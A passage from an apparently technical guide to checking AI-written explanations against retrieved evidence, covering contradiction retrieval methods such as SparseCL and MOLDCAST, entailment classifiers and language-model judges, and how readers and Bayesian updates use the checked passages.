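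The team then built a test that looks easy, using 50,000 short descriptions of what people like. Each query asked who likes a certain thing, and two descriptions were correct. The best encoders placed at most about 20 per cent of the correct descriptions among their first 100 results, while BM25 placed nearly all of them there. When the team replaced words in a 46-document version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89 per cent and one strong encoder's fell by 39 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 original documents at once, answered all 1,000 queries correctly.

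These results concern combinations of passages, not negation. They imply that an encoder may be unable to return exactly the passages that contradict a claim from among many on the same subject, but they do not show which claims this affects. The theorem does not rule out a vector that records the direction of a comparison. Encoders probably record it so faintly because of how people train them.

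### Why a contradiction is not a kind of closeness

Xu and colleagues argue that training an encoder to place contradicting texts close together cannot work with cosine similarity. For example, "wood has a higher specific heat capacity than steel" and "gram for gram, wood takes more heat to warm than steel" both contradict claim (b) but agree with each other. If training moves each of them close to claim (b), they also end up close to each other, and a search for texts that contradict the first will wrongly return the second.

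If two vectors each lie within 20 degrees of a third (a cosine of at least 0.94), they lie within 40 degrees of each other (at least 0.77). Closeness therefore carries over from one pair of texts to the next, weakening at each step, but two texts that contradict a third need not contradict each other. This argument assumes that a text has the same vector whether it is the query or a stored passage. A method can avoid the problem by using different vectors for the two roles or by measuring something other than closeness.

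### SparseCL: counting how few dimensions differ

Xu and colleagues measure something else. They suppose that a contradiction changes one fact and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, while a paraphrase changes many things slightly. Their method, SparseCL, keeps an ordinary encoder and trains a second one so that the vectors of two contradicting texts differ in only a few dimensions. For the difference *x* between two vectors with *D* dimensions, the Hoyer sparsity is

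*H*(*x*) = (√*D* − ‖*x*‖₁/‖*x*‖₂) / (√*D* − 1),

where ‖*x*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and ‖*x*‖₂ is the length of the vector. With four dimensions, the difference (3, 0, 0, 0) gives (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1, the maximum, and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (2 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 0. The measure ignores the overall size of the difference, so a paraphrase with tiny changes in every dimension still scores 0. Two texts can therefore each have a sparse difference from a third and a dense difference from each other, as the argument about contradiction requires.

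The full score is the cosine from the ordinary encoder plus α*H*, with the weight α tuned on separate data. A standard vector index cannot search by *H*, so SparseCL first retrieves the 1,000 passages with the highest cosine, then reorders them by the full score.

To test this, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 write paraphrases and contradictions of passages from two question-answering datasets, and also used a dataset of debate arguments. They scored the first ten results from 0 to 1, giving more credit when correct passages ranked higher. With one encoder, adding *H* raised the score from 0.60 to 0.91 on one GPT-4 dataset and from 0.60 to 0.97 on the other. On the debate arguments, it rose only from 0.66 to 0.70, partly because the best counter-argument in that dataset is often the most similar text.

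### MOLDCAST: one inner product

Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, look for a score that an ordinary index can compute over the whole corpus. Their encoder describes each text by *n* learned slots. Each slot has a commitment *a* between 0 and 1, for whether the text fills the slot, and a value *v*, a short list of numbers for what it fills it with. Two texts clash when both commit to a slot with different values:

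*K*(*q*, *d*) = (1/*n*) Σ *a*ᵩ*a*ₔ‖*v*ᵩ − *v*ₔ‖²,

where the sum runs over the slots, ᵩ marks the query and ₔ the passage. The squared distance expands to ‖*v*ᵩ‖² + ‖*v*ₔ‖² − 2*v*ᵩ·*v*ₔ, and each of these terms is a product of something known from the query and something known from the passage. The clash is therefore the inner product of two lists, which for each slot contain

- for the stored passage: *a*ₔ‖*v*ₔ‖², *a*ₔ, *a*ₔ*v*ₔ
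- for the query: *a*ᵩ, *a*ᵩ‖*v*ᵩ‖², −2*a*ᵩ*v*ᵩ (all divided by *n*).

With one slot, full commitment, a passage value of 2 and a query value of 5, the lists are (4, 1, 2) and (1, 25, −10). Their inner product is 4 + 25 − 20 = 9, which is (5 − 2)². Because a text has one list as a passage and another as a query, it never clashes with itself, and two paraphrases can both clash with a third text without clashing with each other. The final score adds α*K* to the cosine. The cosine finds passages on the subject, and the clash is meant to rank those that disagree higher. Without the cosine, the clash ranks unrelated passages first.

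With 16 slots of 8 numbers, each passage takes 928 stored numbers, compared with 1,536 for SparseCL and 768 for the cosine alone. At four bytes a number, ten million passages take about 37 gigabytes, compared with 61 for SparseCL and 31 for the cosine alone. A version with two slots stores 788 numbers per passage and did equally well on the harder test described below.

On SparseCL's own benchmarks, MOLDCAST and SparseCL performed about equally, with average scores of 0.857 and 0.860. Banerjee and Usbeck then replaced the learned part of every query with the average over all queries, so that part could no longer compare a query with a passage. MOLDCAST kept 79 to 95 per cent of its gain over cosine similarity, and SparseCL kept 28 to 79 per cent. Much of the apparent success at finding contradictions therefore came from recognising the style of contradicting passages. The contradicting passages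 that GPT-4 wrote, for example, often had placeholder names like "John Doe" or an unusual number of denials.

A harder test uses Wikipedia edits in which a changed fact reversed the verdict on a claim. Each query paraphrases one version of a sentence and should retrieve the other version. Every sentence is the right answer to one query and the wrong answer to another, so a retriever cannot succeed by relying on style alone.

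| Method | Contradiction ranked above the agreeing sentence, per cent |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 1.2 |
| SparseCL | 12.1 |
| MOLDCAST, 16 slots | 39.9 |

SparseCL's added score did not help separate the two versions, because a paraphrased query already differs from both in many words, and one changed fact hardly alters how concentrated the difference is. MOLDCAST did better, but it still ranked the agreeing sentence first for about 60 per cent of queries.

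Its success also depends heavily on the kind of edit. In 61 per cent of the test queries the edit changed a number, and the slot values turned out to identify the numbers in a sentence by their form, not their size. As a result, 1,250 clashes with "about 1,200" as much as 9,000 does, and a table that gives steel's specific heat as 500 J/(kg·K) might clash with one that gives the equal value 0.50 J/(g·K). Only 1 per cent of the edits added or removed a negation. The test is weak evidence about claims like (b), which swap two materials and contain no number.

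### Searching for the negated claim

A simpler alternative is to search with a query that opposes the claim. A passage that contradicts the claim may agree with this query, so ordinary similarity search can find it without a new encoder. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on workplace rules. For each rule, a language model wrote a plausible contradicting rule, which the program used as the query. The share of contradictions with a correct match in the first 20 results rose from 81 to 92 per cent in a local government's policies and from 98 to 100 per cent in a university's. In the local government's policies, averaging the similarities to the original and invented rules found slightly fewer, 88 per cent, but ranked the correct matches higher. The team had planted the contradictions, many by reversing a rule or changing a number, so natural ones may be harder to find.

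Sahoo and colleagues got a much worse result in medicine. They filled in 25 templates such as "no effect of" and "fails to show", ran a dense search with each, and ranked the pooled results. The mean reciprocal rank of contradicting abstracts (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct one) was 0.023. In their abstract, they attribute this to the vectors losing the negation, but in their discussion they suggest that the formula for the final ranking caused the low score. The second explanation fits the other results better. A dense search without the templates, followed by a filter that kept only sentences with explicit negation words, scored 0.766, so the encoder could find the contradicting abstracts. The same filter after BM25 scored 0.750.

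That filter would discard a table showing 2.4 for wood and 0.50 for steel, which contradicts claim (b) but contains no negation words. The collection was also small, at 5,183 abstracts. When the team ran the BM25 version on 30 million abstracts for a public evaluation, human judges put its precision on contradictions at 5 per cent. The best of the eight systems judged reached 8.3 per cent. Some of the claims may have had no contradicting abstract.

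An opposing query works best as a positive statement. "Wood has a higher specific heat capacity than steel" is a better query than "steel does not have a higher specific heat capacity than wood", because a retriever may ignore the "not" and return text that supports the original claim. *E-SENS* (2026) handles queries of the form "X but not Y" by scoring passages separately against Y and penalising those that match it, but this adds a scoring step to every search.

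| Method | Numbers stored per passage | Search | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseCL | 1,536 | 1,000 by cosine, then reordered | Misses single changed facts in reworded text |
| MOLDCAST | 788 to 928 | One pass over the whole corpus | Ignores the size of numbers |
| Negated claim | 768, or a word index | Ordinary search, run again | Someone must know what the opposite would be |

Xu and colleagues, like Banerjee and Usbeck, compared their method with a cosine search for the original text. They did not compare it with a search for the text's negation, so it is unclear how much the special training adds over that search. It probably adds less when the opposite of a claim is easy to write, as with a comparison, than when the claim gives a number. The negation of "the town had 1,200 residents" does not supply the true figure, so a method that detects any different number has an advantage.

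For a single explanation with a handful of claims, opposing queries are a good first choice because they need no training and no new index. They should be run through both BM25 and a dense retriever, since BM25 misses synonyms and dense retrievers are weak on numbers and negation. MOLDCAST is worth considering for checking thousands of claims against millions of passages. With any of these methods, the contradicting passage may rank low, so a checker should keep several dozen results and judge each by its content, regardless of score.

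## Judging whether a passage supports, contradicts or only resembles a claim

Once a search has returned its passages, someone, or some program, has to decide what each one means for the claim. Four labels cover most cases:

- Supports: the passage entails the claim.
- Contradicts: the passage and the claim cannot both be true.
- Partly supports: the passage entails one part of the claim, or a narrower version of it.
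- Related only: the passage is on the same subject but does not settle any part of the claim.

Many datasets have no label for partial support, so annotators have to force such passages into one of the others.

### Checking the scope

A passage can share a claim's subject and wording but cover something narrower, broader or only closely related. In *SCIFACT-OPEN* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022), annotators compared the scope of the claim and the abstract in 206 pairs of scientific claims and evidence. The scope matched in only 115 pairs. The abstract was narrower than the claim in 53, broader in 18, and about a closely related subject in 20. One claim was that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, but the abstract covered only women with gynaecological cancer. For such pairs, the annotators rewrote the claim to fit the evidence, which is also worth doing whenever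 a passage is labelled "partly supports".

Language models make scope errors too. In *Frame of Reference* (2026), a model that compared answers agreed with people in 36 of 40 cases, but it tended to overlook details. For example, it accepted "red bottle" when the right answer was "blue bottle".

A short checklist catches most mismatches of this kind. The table applies it to claim (b), that steel has a higher specific heat capacity than wood, and to two passages from the spoon example. "Population" means the group or range of things a statement covers.

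| Check | "Gram for gram, wood takes more heat to warm than steel" | "A cubic centimetre of steel stores more than twice as much heat per degree as a cubic centimetre of wood" |
|---|---|---|
| Same entity? | Yes, steel and wood | Yes, steel and wood |
| Same quantity? | Yes, heat per gram | No, heat per volume |
| Same unit? | Yes, after conversion | Only with the densities |
| Same time? | Not an issue for a material constant | Not an issue |
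| Same population? | Yes, steel and wood in general | Yes |
| Label | Contradicts | Related only |

The population a passage covers makes no difference here, but it matters for claim (a), because a passage about structural steel and dry softwood only partly supports the claim that steel in general conducts heat far better than wood.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a fairly small neural network trained on labelled pairs of sentences. It takes a passage and a claim, in that order, and returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral that add up to 1. The order matters because "steel and copper conduct heat well" entails "steel conducts heat well", but not the reverse.

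*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C, 2026) compared a classifier with three small language models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims. For each claim, all four received the same five sentences from its source. The study scored them by macro-F1, which averages a score from 0 to 1 over the three labels. Each label's score combines precision (the share of verdicts with that label that are right) and recall (the share of true cases of that label that are found). The classifier scored 0.32, and the best language model, Qwen3 8B, scored 0.79.

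Much of this gap comes from the rule for combining the five sentences. The program added up the entailment and contradiction probabilities, giving more weight to more relevant sentences. It left out the neutral probabilities so that four irrelevant sentences could not outweigh one relevant one. For one claim that the source did not settle, 97 per cent of the weighted probability was neutral. Slightly more than half of the remaining 3 per cent was entailment, so the program returned "support". It got 978 of the 1,025 claims that the source did not settle wrong.

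The team had set the rule's threshold on 166 claims that were all either supported or contradicted by their sources, so the tuning could not reveal this fault. On other claims from the same dataset, the classifier was right 74 per cent of the time, about as often as the language models. A safer rule is to label each passage separately and choose "related only" whenever neutral has the highest probability.

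A classifier can also work well on one kind of text and fail on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic scorers in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* They measured AUROC, the chance that a scorer ranks a random supported statement above a random unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.5. One classifier scored 0.90 on short claims but only 0.53 on long answers paired with passages of about 320 words. It scored 0.80 on a different set of long answers with short quoted evidence. Passage length may explain the difference, but the team could not isolate the cause. MiniCheck, which was built to compare claims with documents, scored 0.85 on the set where the classifier scored 0.53.

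### Language models and people as judges

A checker can use a language model as a judge by giving it the claim, the passage, the definitions of the labels and an instruction to rely only on the passage. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues also told their models to watch for numbers, units, experimental conditions, comparisons and qualifiers, which covers much of the checklist. The models still differed widely on the 152 claims that their sources contradicted. Qwen3 correctly labelled 80 per cent of them, Llama 3.1 39 per cent and Mistral 27 per cent. Mistral labelled 57 of them as supported, while Qwen3 labelled only 2 that way.

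Breaking the retrieved text into separate statements first may make a condition or an exception easier to notice. In *PAVE*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model draft an answer, score how well the evidence supported it, and revise it if the score was low. Splitting the evidence into short facts first raised accuracy from 64 to 95 per cent on short factual questions, but only from 72 to 73 per cent on biomedical ones. In a sample of the factual questions, the median answer also shrank from 71 words to 2, so some of the large gain may come from shorter answers rather than better checking.

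A model can also check its own answers. In an early experiment from 2023, researchers searched a corpus with each question and a model's answer, then asked the same model whether the retrieved text supported the answer. Its accuracy was over 80 per cent, but people who read a random sample found wrong answers that the model had judged to be supported.

Two models from different companies may seem to offer a more independent check. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

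κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two judges agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 statements. Kappa was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between either model and people. The models matched the human labels on 93 and 88 per cent of short factual claims, and on 58 and 63 per cent of answers to experts' questions. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

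Human labels are the usual standard, but people also disagree with each other. *A Richly Annotated Corpus for Different Tasks in Automated Fact-Checking* (Hanselowski, Stab and colleagues, 2019) found a kappa of 0.70 between groups of crowdworkers on whether an excerpt supported a claim, and two experts did no better. Kappa was 0.55 on which sentences counted as evidence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human labels with those of GPT-4o and found that most disagreements concerned partial support. When another person and another model reviewed the disputed cases, both agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge. Some of a model judge's apparent errors are therefore errors in the human labels.

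### Half a million abstracts

Before 2022, most tests of scientific claim checking used small collections. Wadden and colleagues searched 500,000 abstracts for evidence on 279 claims that researchers had previously checked against about 5,000. Four systems each selected their 250 highest-confidence pairs of claim and abstract. Annotators read the 732 distinct pairs and found evidence in 251 (34 per cent). The systems' F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were 15 to 30 points lower than on the small collection.

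Part of the drop occurs because a larger corpus contains many more passages that are merely related to the claim. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of the passages that support a claim and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of the rest. If 40 of 100 passages support the claim, the judge accepts 36 of them and 12 others, so three quarters of its "supports" labels are right. If only 10 of 100 support it, the judge accepts 9 of them and 18 others, so a third of the labels are right.

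Training on irrelevant abstracts reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. The precision of a system trained without them fell from 64 to 25 per cent on the large corpus. Another system, trained with 20 irrelevant abstracts for each relevant one, kept its precision at 74 per cent, but its recall fell from 71 to 41 per cent.

Since then, reading a given passage has become easier to automate. The Qwen3 model that scored 0.79 ran on a laptop graphics card and had no training on such claims. Progress on the full task is harder to establish. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports 87.3 per cent accuracy on SciFact-Open, but it describes a collection of 2,064 abstracts and merges contradicted and undecided claims into one label. In the public evaluation on 30 million abstracts described earlier, even the best system was wrong about most of the contradictions it reported.

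### One answer engine, two verdicts

The choice of judge can more than double the share of claims found to be unsupported. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit comments. They split answers into 2,000 small claims and checked each against three sets of comments: those the answer quoted, those it listed as sources but didn't quote, and the most similar unused comments from the same threads. MiniCheck found no support in any set for 28.8 per cent of the claims, while GPT-4o-mini, given the same evidence, found none for 11.0 per cent.

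Both judges flagged 8.7 per cent of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1 per cent, so they gave the same verdict on 77.6 per cent. If each judge had flagged claims at random at its own overall rate, they would have agreed on 66.5 per cent, so kappa is about 0.33. Goyal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42 for quoted comments and 0.09 for the unused ones. The true share of unsupported claims could fall outside the range of 8.7 to 31.1 per cent, since both judges may be wrong about the same claim. The ranking of topics may be more reliable, since answers about finance had the highest share of unsupported claims under both judges.

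When two judges disagree about a passage, it is better to send the case to a person than to label every disagreement "not enough evidence". Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues applied that label whenever Qwen3 and the classifier disagreed, which corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overrode 133 correct ones. The verdicts on which the two agreed were right 91 per cent of the time, so agreement is still useful evidence that a verdict is correct.

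### Claims that need several passages

Checking a comparison such as claim (b) may require one passage with the value for steel and another with the value for wood. Neither contradicts the claim alone, so a judge given them one at a time will label both "related only". Even the misleading per-volume passage can help to refute the claim if it gives its figures, 3.9 J/(cm³·K) for steel and 1.7 for wood. Dividing these by the densities, 7.8 and 0.72 g/cm³, gives 0.50 and 2.4 J/(g·K), the reverse of the order in claim (b).

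Judging passages together risks letting the judge fill gaps in the evidence from memory. In *INTEGROUND*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave judges the complete evidence for a statement, the complete evidence with distracting additions, only part of the evidence, or a set that did not establish the statement. The additions made little difference. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on school science statements, where guessing gives 50%.

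| Judge | Complete evidence | Part of the evidence | Uninformative set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 87.1 | 79.4 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9 | 18.8 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 34.4 | 54.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.7 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 67.9 | 88.8 |

Given only the sentence "The northern hemisphere is a kind of hemisphere of earth", Llama and Claude 3 Sonnet wrongly answered that it entailed the statement that the northern hemisphere has the most sunlight in summer. Some other failures are less serious, because the missing sentence can be as trivial as "a hemisphere of earth is a kind of place", which most people would assume without noticing.

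These models date from 2024, and behaviour can change a lot between releases, as the two versions of Claude show. GPT-4o also made the opposite error, recognising complete evidence only 48 per cent of the time on questions that combine facts about subjects such as films and cars. For an explanation in physics, where the model can probably supply the missing fact from its training, a useful test is to remove one necessary passage and ask again. If the verdict is still "supports", it did not depend on that passage.

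### Support for false claims

A correct "supports" label means that the passage entails the claim, but the claim may still be false. Hanselowski and colleagues built a corpus of 6,422 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes had investigated, with 16,509 excerpts from its evidence. Crowdworkers labelled 40.8 per cent of the excerpts as supporting their claim and 13.7 per cent as refuting it, but Snopes had rated 45.8 per cent of the claims false and only 10.3 per cent true. A claim's rating correlated only weakly (0.16) with its number of supporting excerpts minus its number of refuting ones.

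Much of this is due to the sources. About 30 per cent of the linked documents came from false-news or satirical sites, which fact-checkers have to quote to debunk them. An ordinary search would probably return a smaller share of such pages, but a search for a false claim tends to return pages that repeat it. Honest sources can also mislead, and Huang and colleagues warn that evidence may be incomplete, outdated or biased even when it strongly supports an answer.

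Good sources also conflict. Of the 81 claims in SciFact-Open with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had abstracts on both sides, often because the abstracts differed in scope. For example, most of the evidence refuted the claim that alcohol reduces cancer risk, but one abstract reported a lower risk of thyroid cancer. A checker should therefore record each passage's source and scope with its label, and decide separately how much the passages together should change confidence in the claim.

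### Finding nothing

A search that finds nothing does not contradict a claim, because it supplies no conflicting passage. It may also have missed relevant evidence. When Wadden and colleagues searched for 209 known pieces of evidence, 22 did not appear among the first 50 results for their claims.

Whether a search finds anything also depends on how much people have written about the subject. Half of the evidence in SciFact-Open concerned 34 of the 279 claims. The search found 19 abstracts on whether genes partly determine obesity, and none on how blocking a particular enzyme affects mice with a particular tumour mutation. The lack of abstracts is no reason to think the claim about mice is false. An empty search counts against a claim only if the corpus would very probably contain a passage supporting a true claim of that kind, and the search would very probably have found it.

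For this reason, "unsupported" is a poor label for an explanation's claims. In the spoon example, it would apply to both claim (b), which the table of constants contradicts, and claim (c), which is true but which the table doesn't cover.

### Testing a judge on a hand-labelled sample

For a single explanation, a person can read every passage. A checker who wants to automate the work should first test the judge on the kind of text it will see. When Ding and colleagues chose the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applied it to a fourth, it did worse on average than one fixed classifier used throughout. A test might run as follows:

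1. Draw at least 100 pairs of claim and passage from the actual search results, with every label represented.
2. Have two people label them with the scope checklist, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settle their disagreements by discussion.
3. Run the judge and count its labels before trusting any of them. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a judge appeared never to have returned the verdict "incorrect". The program that read its output was looking for the word "correct", which "incorrect" contains. "Supported" and "unsupported" invite the same mistake.
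4. Compare the labels pair by pair. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters gave almost the same average score for how well answers matched their sources, 1.67 and 1.63 out of 2, but kappa was only 0.40.
5. Calculate the judge's sensitivity, the share of truly supporting passages that it accepts, and its specificity, the share of the others that it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from items that people and the judge have each labelled. Do the same for "contradicts".

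If the judge accepts 36 of 40 supporting passages and 12 of 60 others, its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.8, as in the earlier arithmetic. The two numbers can also correct a total. If the judge accepts a share *p* of a new set of passages, the share that truly support their claims is about

(*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For *p* = 0.27 this gives 0.07/0.7, or 10 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the judge's error rates, the size of the hand-labelled sample, whether the totals are corrected, and confidence intervals. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor. Even with a fairly good judge, a small sample makes the corrected share imprecise. With 12 errors in 60, the true error rate could plausibly be from 12 to 32 per cent, and the corrected share from zero to 19 per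 cent. To narrow that range, the checker needs to label more passages that do not support their claims, because uncertainty about specificity matters most when few passages offer real support.

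## Weighing retrieved passages as additional evidence

Once each passage has a label, a checker can use the labels to choose among explanations, repair one, inform a reader, or update a degree of belief in a claim.

### Choosing among explanations

A model that answers the same question several times often gives different reasons, and sometimes different answers. He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *Rethinking with Retrieval*, give an early method for choosing among them. Their example is the question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" One possible explanation has Aristotle dying in 2000, after the first laptop appeared in 1980, and concludes that he did. Two others put his death in 322 BC and conclude that he did not, though one of them wrongly dates the laptop to 2000. The method has five steps:

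1. Sample nine or ten explanations from the model, each ending in an answer.
2. For each sentence of each explanation, retrieve ten Wikipedia paragraphs with BM25 and keep the one closest in meaning.
3. Run an entailment classifier on that paragraph and the sentence.
4. Score each explanation by adding up the scores of its sentences.
5. Add up the scores of all explanations that share an answer, and choose the answer with the highest total.

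A sentence scores *M* − *C* when *M* is above 0.5 and *E* − *C* otherwise, where *M* is the similarity between the sentence and the paragraph, *E* is the entailment score and *C* is the contradiction score.

On 229 yes-or-no questions that need several facts, GPT-3 answered 77.7 per cent correctly with this method and 73.4 per cent with a simple majority vote among the same number of explanations, a difference of ten questions. On 169 questions about dates and times, with a different knowledge source, the gain was three questions. Searching with the original question instead of the separate sentences eliminated the gain on the first set.

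The scoring rule is crude in three ways. Above a similarity of 0.5, it counts resemblance as support and does not use the entailment score, so the passage about cubic centimetres would probably raise the score of claim (b). It penalises outright contradiction too little, so a sentence with a similarity of 0.96 and a contradiction score of 0.95 gets 0.01, about the same as a sentence for which the search found nothing relevant. It also favours long explanations, because it adds scores instead of averaging them. Scoring each claim +1 for "supports", −1 for "contradicts" and 0 otherwise, then dividing by the number of claims, would avoid all three faults.

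He and colleagues call the best-scoring explanation the most "faithful", but their score measures only agreement with the retrieved text.

A search for the claim alone can miss the passage that connects it to the question. In *Retrieving Support to Rank Answers in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Zhang, Moschitti and Vu (2025) therefore search for the question and answer together, using a dense retriever trained on passages that justify an answer. In one example, the question is when season 6 of *The Next Step* starts, and a candidate answer is that "the series" will return for a sixth season in 2018. A sentence that nearly repeats this answer helps little because it doesn't name the series either. A sentence that describes *The Next Step* as a Canadian teen drama series is more useful.

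On one set of questions, a system answered 28.7 per cent correctly without retrieved text. Adding passages from an ordinary dense retriever lowered this to 22.2 per cent, which shows that bad evidence can be worse than none. Passages from the new retriever raised accuracy to 29.0 per cent, and further training of the retriever and the later steps raised it to 33.1. The final retriever placed a useful passage among its first 200 results for 71.6 per cent of queries, compared with 12 per cent for the ordinary one, but even after reranking, a useful passage came first for only 29.7 per cent. Because this retriever is trained to find supporting passages, a checker should still run a query for evidence against each answer.

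### Repairing an explanation

When passages contradict part of an explanation, a program can rewrite that part. RARR, the system that Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) present in *Attributed Text Generation via Post-hoc Research and Revision*, does this for the output of any language model:

1. **Search.** A language model writes questions that cover what the text asserts. The system sends each one to Google, cuts the top five pages into stretches of four sentences, and keeps the most relevant stretch.
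2. **Comparison.** The model states which answer to the question the text implies and which answer the evidence implies.
3. **Edit.** If the two differ, the model changes the text to agree with the evidence. The system rejects edits that are large compared with the original text.

The comparison prevents needless changes. Without it, the system rewrote a statement that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef, because a retrieved page named ships' ballast water as a major route for invasive marine species in general.

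The wording of the search also affects which passages are found. One text said that California grows more peaches than any other state. Searching for that sentence found an article that supported it, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina.

When RARR edited reasoning that Google's PaLM model wrote for yes-or-no questions, the share of sentences fully supported by the evidence rose from 24.5 to 31.5 per cent. Human judges found that 92.6 per cent of the edited texts kept their original intent. Gao and colleagues count a sentence as supported if any source supports it, even if another contradicts it.

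Correcting a fact in an explanation can break its reasoning, as one of RARR's failures shows. When asked whether Homer Simpson needs two hands' worth of fingers to count to five, PaLM wrote that he has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand. RARR found that he has four and corrected the number but left the conclusion unchanged, so the conclusion no longer followed from the premise.

The edit also removes the best clue to why PaLM got the question wrong. In the spoon example, a similar edit would replace claim (b) with the true statement that wood has the higher specific heat capacity. Every claim in the explanation would then be true, and a reader could not tell that the model had made a mistake. The new sentence also could not show how the model reached its answer, because it was added afterwards from another source.

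The edited text is better for someone who only wants to understand spoons, but deciding how far to trust the model requires the original. A checker who repairs an explanation should therefore keep the original claim, the passage and the edit together, and check again whether the conclusion follows.

### Informing a reader

A checker can also leave the explanation unchanged and show the passages to whoever has to decide. Si, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) with 80 crowdworkers, split into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims written to be hard to check, half of them true. Some saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and others saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those paragraphs.

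People judged claims correctly 59 per cent of the time with the claim alone, 73 per cent with the retrieved passages and 74 per cent with GPT-3.5's explanation. They took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 with the passages. But GPT-3.5's verdicts were wrong for 22 per cent of the claims, and on those claims people did worse with the explanation than with the claim alone.

| What readers saw | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right, per cent | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong, per cent |
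|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Passages | 79 | 54 |
| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |

Showing a case for each side raised accuracy by 21 points where the single explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 where it was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if more than 40 per cent of the explanations are wrong. Adding passages to the explanation raised accuracy on the wrong ones from 35 to 43 per cent, but with such small groups the difference was not statistically significant. Reading the explanation with the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than reading the passages alone.

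Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult questions together with a model's answers. When the model was wrong, 21.8 per cent of final answers were right if people saw only the model's answer. The figure was 17.2 per cent with an explanation, 31.8 per cent with links to sources, and 23.1 per cent with both.

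Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened one were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not, although people who open sources may be more careful anyway. Leaving links unopened is risky because citations can distort their sources. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that 30.6 per cent of 761,495 citations from ten models that search the web did so.

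Readers look at evidence far more often when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people could open two documents in the same window as a model's verdict. Sixty-four per cent opened both documents for every claim, and three people opened none. Participants accepted 36 per cent of the wrong verdicts, and adding an explanation had no detectable effect on that rate. Explanations did reduce the share of people who opened all the documents, from 83 per cent to 55 and 57 per cent for the two kinds tested. The documents did not name their sources, and some people took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

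Seeing the evidence may not change how much people rely on an answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence. People trusted the answers less after using it but relied on them as much as before.

In a debate, the two sides can respond to each other, unlike the paired explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of GPT-4o argue for opposite verdicts over three rounds, citing sources, and a person then decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that the benefit depends on who is judging, so a format that helps human readers may not help another model.

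On this evidence, the safest way to present a checked explanation is to print the deciding sentence from each passage next to the claim, with its source, and to include the sentences that contradict the claim.

### Updating a degree of belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a supporting passage should raise confidence in a claim. Let *T* mean that the claim is true, *F* that it is false, and *S* that the search reports support. Then

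P(*T* | *S*) / P(*F* | *S*) = P(*T*) / P(*F*) × P(*S* | *T*) / P(*S* | *F*).

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after the search reports support. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the search. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the search reports support for true claims as for false ones.

Suppose that 60 per cent of a model's claims on a subject are true, and that the search reports support for 90 per cent of true claims and 45 per cent of false ones. The odds beforehand are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.45 = 2, so the odds afterwards are 3, which is a probability of 0.75. Counting 100 claims gives the same result:

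| | Support found | No support found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| False claims | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Share true | 75% | 21% | 60% |

The result depends as much on how often the search finds support for false claims (45 per cent) as on how often it finds support for true ones (90 per cent). If the rate for false claims were only 9 per cent, finding support would raise the probability to 0.94. If it were 90 per cent, finding support would leave the probability at 0.60.

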